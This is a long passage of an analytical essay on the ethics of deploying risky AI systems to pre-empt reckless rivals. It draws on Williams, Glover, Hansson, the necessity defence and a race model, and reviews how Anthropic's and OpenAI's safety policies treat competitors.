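Consequentialists set *k* at 1. Williams attributed to them a doctrine of negative responsibility, under which people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about. He rejected this doctrine, but he doubted that the distinction between action and inaction could settle the hardest cases. He thought the distinction was of great moral importance but too unclear to rely on heavily. Glover was more sceptical. He found it hard to see why shooting a man should be much worse than refusing to shoot him, knowing that somebody else will then do it.

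It is often unclear whether an AI catastrophe would count as the deployer's doing or a rival's. If a rival launches early because the deployment alarmed it, or runs a stolen copy of the deployer's system, some of the remaining risk from rivals is also the deployer's doing. The weight *k* should apply to that part as well, which lowers the limit on own-failure probability.

### Jim and George

Williams tested negative responsibility on two invented cases. In one, Jim happens to arrive in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners. The captain offers to release the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams thought a utilitarian would find it obvious that Jim should shoot. He accepted that this might be right, but he didn't think it was obvious.

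Jim has a much better justification than the deployer, because the prisoners are begging him to accept and the one he shoots would have died anyway. Nobody has begged an AI company to take a 4% risk of killing them. If the failures in the main example are independent, in 80% of the cases where the deployer's system kills everyone, no rival would have done so had the deployer held back. That share is smaller if alignment is hard for every developer, and it was about 43% in the earlier example with an easy world and a hard one.

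Williams argued that calling Jim squeamish for refusing to shoot would persuade only people who already accept the utilitarian view. On that view, Jim's horror is an unpleasant feeling to weigh against twenty lives, so it counts for almost nothing. But Jim takes his horror as a sign that shooting the man would be wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is mistaken.

Glover thought this reply had limits. People can ignore a moral feeling without losing their integrity if they decide on reflection that it doesn't fit their other beliefs. An atheist who still feels guilty about missing church might do this. An engineer's dread before a launch could be such a feeling, but it could also come from something the engineer has noticed about the system. In that case, it is evidence about *f* and belongs in the calculation.

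In Williams's other case, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children, and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to a keener man who will advance the research faster. Williams expected many readers to doubt that accepting could be right.

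George's reasoning resembles that of a developer that wants to be at the frontier because less careful people will otherwise be there. But George keeps the keener man out by filling the laboratory's only vacancy, so his reason applies only to a developer whose deployment stops a rival from running its own system.

Williams's deeper objection to utilitarianism was that it lets other people's plans dictate what a person must do. It requires Jim to kill because Pedro is about to, and George to build weapons because the keener man wants to. If Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, because the decision to shoot would still be the captain's. A developer that claims its rivals have left it no choice makes the same false claim, even if their recklessness gives it a good reason to deploy.

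This objection applies better to people than to companies. George's wife has some reason to care about his integrity, but Williams conceded that the prisoners rightly have no interest in Jim's. The eight billion people at risk likewise have no interest in a company's sense of itself. They do have an interest in whether the company keeps its commitments, because other developers are more likely to hold back if they trust it to do the same.

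Williams also described a person who finds certain choices so monstrous that moral reasoning can't yield an answer to them. He contrasted this person with the utilitarian, who would have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and seven million and one. A developer that already has the system can't avoid choosing between 320 million deaths and 448 million, though comparing them may look like the same kind of arithmetic, because leaving the system switched off is one of the options. Finding the choice monstrous is a better reason to avoid getting into that position.

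### If somebody else would do it anyway

Glover began with a scientist who agrees that his country shouldn't develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because someone else would if he didn't. A hired killer or a police torturer could use the same excuse, since somebody can always be found for those jobs. Glover still thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find the excuse very hard to refute.

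Glover answered by looking more closely at the consequences of refusing. A scientist who turns the job down can do more useful research instead. The refusal may also lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admitted that an obscure scientist might have almost no such influence, whereas somebody like Bertrand Russell could have a great deal.

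A leading AI developer is much more like Russell than like the obscure scientist. Governments and competitors watch it closely, and it will find it harder to argue for restraint once it has launched.

Glover thought people often underrated spirals, in which each act makes the next one more likely. When people sell a currency, for instance, confidence in it falls and others sell too. A launch could start a spiral of launches, and the deployer should include that possibility in its estimate of *s*. In the main example, a spiral that raised the remaining rival risk from 15% to 17% would bring the total risk to 20.3%, slightly higher than the risk without deployment. Glover warned that it is often impossible to say where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

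He didn't claim that such effects always settle the matter against taking the job. He also rejected the popular test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same, when that means ignoring what others will actually do. A state that disarmed on that reasoning while its enemies kept their weapons might be annihilated. Similarly, a developer can't justify holding back just on the grounds that the world would be safer if every developer held back.

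But Glover did think people are responsible for contributions too small to notice. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No bandit has caused any villager a noticeable loss, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Where harm is a matter of degree, Glover held each person responsible for his share of the total.

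English judges faced a harder version of this problem with asbestos. Mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, can appear decades after a worker breathes in asbestos dust, and a worker exposed in several jobs can't prove which employer's dust caused it. The usual rule requires proof that a particular employer's negligence probably made the difference, so the worker couldn't recover damages from any of them. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords held each negligent employer liable because each had materially increased the risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, it limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament soon reversed that for mesothelioma, so a victim can recover the full amount from any one of the liable employers.

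A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from escaping liability for a disaster by arguing that a rival might equally well have caused it. But it wouldn't follow that a defensive deployment is wrong. The employers in *Fairchild* had breached a duty to their workers, and exposing them to dust protected nobody. A defensive deployer is more like a firm whose work gives off some dust but whose ventilation removes a larger amount of its neighbours' dust. The rule also works only if someone survives to sue, so it can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

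### Risk without consent

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that adding up probable harms leaves out much of what matters about imposing a risk. In an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares throwing a brick at someone from a high building with throwing one off it without checking whether anybody is below. The two acts differ morally in a way that probabilities alone don't obviously capture. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, adds that the usual calculation doesn't distinguish taking a serious risk for one's own benefit from exposing someone else to that risk for one's own benefit.

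This is difficult to turn into a workable rule. Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. If any increase in risk were a violation, driving through a town would be one. If everyone exposed to a risk had to consent, each person could veto it, and Hansson expected this to produce a society of stalemates. The rivals that a defensive deployment is meant to restrain would also have a veto.

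Some philosophers replace actual consent with what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever has the best expected result, which would favour the main deployment. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. His rule gives little help here, because the worst possible result is everyone dying, whether or not the developer deploys. Hansson sees little use for such thought experiments in judging real risks.

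He proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden. Others may expose a person to risk as part of what he calls an "equitable social system of risk-taking" if it leaves the person better off. Driving is the simplest case, because drivers endanger one another and each gets to drive in return.

A defensive deployment meets part of this condition because, if the figures are right, it benefits everyone by lowering their risk by the same amount. But the company also gains revenue and influence that the people it endangers don't share. Those people can't impose a comparable risk in return, and a system that let them do so would be disastrous. If 17 developers each took an independent 4% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 50%.

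One reply is that nobody consented to the rivals' 20% risk either. That is a strong reason to stop the rivals. But it justifies exposing people to a further risk only if they gain from it, and they have to take the deployer's word that they do.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) gives a reason to be wary of that word. He imagines carefully checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse, because the higher stakes give him reason to reconsider whether it is empty. Likewise, a developer may know that its system is safe enough to sell but not whether it is safe enough to stake eight billion lives on.

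Hansson adds that, for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a member of the public thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer's reasoning is worthless and that, if it is, the system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. That person's estimate of *f* is 8.6% rather than 4%. This is above the 5.9% break-even probability, so they can reject the deployment without any mistake in reasoning.

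### Lesser evils and the defence of necessity

People who believe in rights often accept that one may infringe them to prevent something much worse, which philosophers call a lesser-evil justification. Those who accept it usually want the harm averted to be many times the harm done, as it is when Jim shoots one man to save nineteen others. Averting 448 million deaths by imposing 320 million wouldn't meet that standard, because the harm averted is only 1.4 times the harm done.

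The defence of necessity in criminal law is similar. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for state laws, covers a person who breaks the law believing this is necessary to avoid an evil. The text, as reproduced in *Justification*, requires only that the evil avoided be greater than the one the law was meant to prevent, so a ratio of 1.4 to 1 would be enough.

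In practice the defence is much narrower. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states had refused to enact any form of it, and he called the Code's version "bad law almost everywhere". The Code would also allow killing innocent people in some circumstances, which departs from a long tradition. In 1884 English judges convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive. Lyons (2013) describes their case as expressing the traditional view that nobody may take innocent lives even when every possible outcome involves innocent deaths.

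Deploying an AI system may not be a crime, so the defence is useful here mainly because lawmakers had to spell out its conditions. The deployer would have to believe that deploying was necessary. It couldn't honestly claim this if it had a safer alternative, such as the patching tool. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils*, a statute based on the Code, also requires the harm to be imminent, which would probably exclude a risk from rival developers that is spread over several years. But the legislature's *Commentary on §703-302* quotes the argument that if necessity doesn't apply where inaction would very probably be disastrous, it can never apply.

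The Code also limits the defence for someone who was reckless or negligent in bringing about the emergency or in judging that the act was necessary. That person can't use the defence against a charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough, such as recklessly endangering others.

This limit matters for a developer whose own work sped up the race. Suppose that, in the main example, the rival risk is 20% because rivals hurried to keep up with the developer, and would have been 14% if the developer had never existed. Deploying lowers the total risk from 20% to 18.4%, which makes the world safer but undoes only 1.6 of the 6 percentage points the developer added.

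Williams acknowledged that examples like Jim's exclude questions about how a person got into the situation. Jim got into his by accident, but a developer that warned about an AI race while training ever larger models could hardly say that it hadn't foreseen one.

Still, the developer's past fault doesn't make it wrong to reduce the danger now. An arsonist who has the only hose should put out the fire he started. The Code's limit is consistent with this, because it concerns whether a person can escape punishment, not whether he should respond to the emergency. So the developer may be right to deploy and still deserve blame for making the deployment necessary. If deploying removed that blame, companies would have less reason to avoid starting races.

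### Who could approve the risk

*Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that when a defendant pleads necessity under the Code, the judge or jury, not the defendant, decides at trial which evil was the lesser. No trial could follow an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, so an independent judgment would have to come before the deployment.

A company's board can't authorize the deployment on behalf of the people at risk, even if its members study the evidence carefully and mean well, because those people didn't choose the board and can't remove it. The board's members also stand to gain from the launch, and the company that most wants to deploy is probably the one with the most mistaken estimates.

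Anthropic partly recognised this in its first safety policy, published in 2023. According to the policy brief by Williams and colleagues, the policy said the company might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with governments. Consultation makes it more likely that somebody will notice a mistake, but the company still makes the decision.

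An elected government has a better claim to decide. It can demand the evidence and hear from opponents, and voters can later remove it. But the United States has about 4% of the world's population, so about 306 million of the 320 million expected deaths would be among people with no vote there. Even the American and Chinese governments acting together would represent little more than a fifth of the people at risk.

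An international body would represent more of the people at risk, though none has a clear mandate to accept a risk of this kind for humanity. If it required unanimity, the state whose developer posed the danger could block the defence. Majority voting would avoid this, but the outvoted minority would face the same 4% risk as everyone else. A decision by such a body would still be much closer to Hansson's equitable system than a decision by one company, because those at risk would have a say in the rules and could apply them to every developer.

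If no such body exists when the emergency comes, a developer might still be right to deploy, much as a passer-by may be right to break into a burning house without the owner's permission. The developer would need a far larger advantage than the main example offers and would have to be willing to answer for the decision afterwards. Unlike the passer-by, though, a developer with a lead of several months has time to show its evidence to governments before the danger is close. If it withholds that evidence until it is too late to ask anyone, it is partly to blame for the lack of time.

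## Company safety rules that refer to competitors

The emergency clause in Anthropic's 2023 policy describes a defensive deployment, in which the company might loosen its restrictions to help stop a reckless developer. Outside such an emergency, competitors' actions did not change the policy's requirements. When Anthropic measured how much a model increased the risk of catastrophe, its baseline included tools such as search engines and textbooks but excluded other companies' models.

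The rules AI companies have written since then mostly rely on the weaker argument that a company may relax its safeguards because doing so would add little to the danger others have already created, even if it makes no one safer.

### The 2024 footnote

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024 and made small revisions the next year, the last of them in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under the main provisions, if a model became capable enough to need stronger safeguards and Anthropic couldn't provide them or an adequate substitute, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable.

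A footnote made an exception for cases where a competitor had passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike the emergency clause, the footnote didn't require Anthropic's model to be useful against the competitor's.

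The same document used a different baseline to decide which models were dangerous. Anthropic judged whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon by comparing it with the online resources of 2023. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% with those resources, 1% with unprotected access to either a rival's model or Anthropic's, and 1.1% with unprotected access to both. Compared with the 2023 baseline, Anthropic's model adds 0.9 percentage points and needs strong safeguards. Once the rival's model is available, Anthropic's adds only 0.1 points, and the footnote could excuse Anthropic from providing those safeguards.

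### What changed in version 3

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. It explained the change in the policy, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The earlier policy had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

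The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every developer make a strong argument that even an employee with the highest level of access couldn't use the system to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

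Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which he presented as his own view. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. He thought it had been too easy to get the impression that the company was making commitments it could not later change.

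The footnote supports his point about the warning. But the footnote applied only if a competitor had passed a dangerous threshold without protections or was about to, and Anthropic dropped its broader commitment while saying that the situation it feared had not arisen. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, said version 3 abandons any unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That freedom is less useful than a promise to pause, because a competitor deciding whether to slow down can't count on Anthropic to use it.

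Version 3 also makes comparison with competitors a formal part of Anthropic's decisions. The company defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its own systems are "relatively lower" given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of this argument, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

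Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, must also approve it. This is a real check that the 2024 footnote lacked. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy, so one of the two executives whose decision needs the extra approval may be the one who decides whether marginal risk analysis played a "major" role.

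### Anthropic's promises about competitors

An appendix to version 3.4 lists three situations in which competitors' conduct would require Anthropic to be more careful. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic would need evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will imminently develop one, and no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
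| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's promise about a lead agrees with the earlier timing result that a developer should spend most of its lead on safety. But the promise lapses when rivals catch up, whereas the timing formula still limits the probability of the developer's own failure, though less strictly.

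None of the promises covers a competitor that is both close behind and careless, although that is the situation a defensive deployment is meant for. Anthropic also wouldn't have to delay if it couldn't tell how good a close competitor's safeguards were. In both cases it would rely on its general judgment of whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix leaves out, and that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

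The promise about a lead may already apply. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in a filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Since the promise covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", a finding about future models could be enough to make it apply.

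Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was close, and its chief executive, Amodei, has suggested the opposite. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports his view that only a few months often separate the leading American developers. He was explaining why it was a substantial step for Anthropic to delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which he said no incident had prompted. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up part of its lead voluntarily, but six weeks is a modest share of a lead of several months.

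### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. Under this clause, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach, so these conditions may not last.

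| Rule | What others must have done | Why the company may relax its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe | AI could help to prevent it |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A competitor has passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | Anthropic would add little risk |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | The overall risk would not meaningfully increase |
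| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Other developers' systems unavoidably pose risks | Anthropic's own risk is relatively lower |

Only the 2023 rule requires the company's AI to help against the danger at all. If failures are independent and a system has no effect on rivals, it adds *f*(1 − *r*) to the total risk, where *f* is its own chance of failure and *r* is the rival risk. A system with a 4% chance of failure adds 3.2 percentage points when the rival risk is 20%, but only 0.4 points when the rival risk is 90%. A company that counted anything under one point as "little" could therefore release that system once the rival risk passed 75%, even if the release protected nobody.

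The same standard can reject a deployment that would help a great deal. A 15% chance of catastrophe is too large to count as a small addition, but in the earlier example with five rivals, a system that dangerous still cut the total risk by more than half.

### What a company would have to verify

Before using the 2024 footnote or OpenAI's clause, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is dangerously capable, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker than the company's own, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would leave the total risk roughly unchanged. In a 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, Williams and colleagues doubted that companies could judge their competitors reliably.

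Even a company that knew everything about its competitor couldn't be sure that relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk unchanged. Suppose a rival has released a model that helps people make biological weapons. A second unprotected model adds no risk only if, for as long as it is available, everyone who would misuse it would otherwise have misused the rival's model with equal success. That may be true if the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them. But if the rival repairs its safeguards a month later, or a government orders it to withdraw the model, the company that relaxed its own safeguards becomes the source of the danger.

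The argument is weaker still for misalignment. A second model may not help a terrorist who already has one, but a second misaligned system is another possible cause of a catastrophe. The deployer's system adds to the total risk unless it fails only in cases where a rival's would have failed anyway.

The word "unavoidably" is important in Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis. If a company could lower the risk from a rival by sharing a safeguard, supporting a law or slowing down, that risk isn't unavoidable, and the company shouldn't treat it as fixed. Anthropic must at least report what it has done to encourage regulation.

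### How standards slip

Williams and colleagues warned that clauses like these could erode safety standards suddenly or gradually. In the sudden case, one developer releases a dangerous system without safeguards, and the others relax theirs in response. Suppose four careful developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 4% chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 6%. If the careful developers all drop to the careless one's standard, it rises to 18.5%.

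Total risk can also rise gradually, without a dramatic release. Five developers could each decide in turn that a 4% risk of catastrophe is acceptable given what the others are doing, and the total would reach 18.5% even though no single decision would look like the cause. The first developer adds 4 percentage points, but the fifth adds only 3.4, because part of its risk falls in cases where another system would already have caused a catastrophe. A developer that considers only its own addition would therefore find the fifth launch the easiest to justify.

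Gradual erosion of safety standards is harder to notice than an announced change, and a clause that requires a clear trigger doesn't prevent it. OpenAI's framework at least required the company to announce that it was responding to a particular competitor. A company that loosens its idea of "acceptable" a little with each release may never have to announce anything.

GovAI was more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its review of version 3. It welcomed the new risk reports and safety roadmaps as gains in transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. On balance, it thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it wouldn't keep. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. It left open whether the change would do more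 good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

### A model of the race

Game theory gives some idea of when competition leads developers to take fewer precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, assuming that only the winner's system matters. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *x* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *x*. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − ε if another team wins safely, where ε measures the enmity between the teams. If ε = 1, a team regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

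The danger rises with enmity and, in general, with the number of teams. It is also higher when μ is small, because skill then matters less relative to cutting corners. If *n* teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, each chooses a precaution level of μ/(*n*ε), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity (ε = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity is halved, each team chooses the maximum level and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

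Information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams at full enmity know each other's capability as well as their own, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader takes precautions of *x*, the follower can still win by taking precautions slightly below *x* − *d*. The follower gains nothing from a rival's victory, so it will do this whenever *x* is greater than *d*. The leader therefore can't take precautions larger than its lead without letting the follower win. When each team knows only its own capability, it takes precautions equal to half of that capability. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

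| Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A team that knows nothing about the teams' relative skill has to allow for a large gap, in which case skipping a precaution would probably not change who wins. Two teams that learn they are nearly level know that skipping a minor precaution could decide the race. A team that learns it is far ahead has less reason to skip precautions, but it can't take more than full precautions, so the safety gained in that case doesn't make up for the safety lost when teams are level.

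Anthropic's promise about a lead resembles the leader's behaviour in the model when both capabilities are public, where the leader takes full precautions if its lead is large. The version 2.2 commitment, leaving aside its footnote, was closer to a promise to take full precautions whatever the rival did. The two can be compared in the model using two teams at full enmity, with μ = 2 and both capabilities public. If they race, the chance of disaster is 42%. If one team always takes full precautions and the other knows it, the chance falls to 17%, because the other team can now win while taking more precautions.

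This result counts against Anthropic's argument for dropping the commitment, but it assumes that the rival is careless only because it is racing. If the rival never takes any precautions, the same promise raises the chance of disaster from 71% to 87.5%, because the rival wins more often. Whether a unilateral commitment helps therefore depends on why rivals are careless. A company that wants to drop such a commitment should have evidence that its rivals would be just as reckless without the pressure to race.

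Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is probably among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. But he said Anthropic's strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use competition for staff and customers to make other companies adopt them, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He conceded that this strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's race for the lead makes others race towards superintelligence too. He thought this a poor trade for safety practices he considers badly inadequate.

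The model leaves out much of the real situation. In reality, several companies' systems can run at once, so a company that finishes second can still cause a catastrophe. Another simplification is that the model's teams know exactly how much their precautions improve safety.

### Whether the remedies work

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor achieves little if the margin can be tiny. Suppose the least careful of five developers has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the others have chances of 3.9%, 3.8%, 3.7% and 3.6%. Each of these four can claim to be more protective than the one before, but the total risk is 17.6%, compared with 18.5% if all five were at 4%. If each had to be half as dangerous as the one before, the total would be 7.6%. That rule would be much harder to apply, because a company would have to measure how much more protective its safeguards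 were than a rival's, as well as whether they were more protective at all.

Anthropic promises to match the safety standard of competitors that can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model can show this, so a single careless rival would release Anthropic from the promise rather than lower the standard it has to match.

Publishing absolute risk helps against gradual erosion because it stops a company from mentioning only the small amount it adds. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. But if five developers each honestly published a risk of 4%, somebody else would still have to calculate the combined risk of 18.5%. The developers would also have to publish numbers, because nobody can combine five ratings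 of "low".

Where a company discloses its findings matters too. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, although the company said further reports would follow. An investor reading the prospectus could have learned of the determination before an AI researcher who followed the company's safety publications.

Outside review is the most promising remedy, and it has already produced a useful disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's warning threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the risk report implied that progress had sped up by a factor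 of 1.97, just short of the doubling that the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

Readers can't fully check that judgment, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them could show other developers how to go faster.

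The race model partly supports that second reason, since teams that know more about one another's capabilities may cut more corners. An evaluator that sees the details and publishes only its conclusions avoids part of the problem, but even a company's conclusion that its research has doubled in speed could alarm competitors. The public most needs such a review to describe the safeguards, and the model gives no reason to keep those secret.

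Another weakness is that the board may approve a decision before the external review is finished. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed before the board approves a decision and may eventually require this. Its policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the trust asks for one.

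METR also examined only Anthropic, so its review can't test a claim that the company adds little to the danger from other developers. Amodei has proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier companies. According to Mathur, it would also let regulators block training or releases if they consider the risks unacceptable. A regulator with that power over every developer in its country wouldn't have to accept any of those developers' risks as unavoidable.
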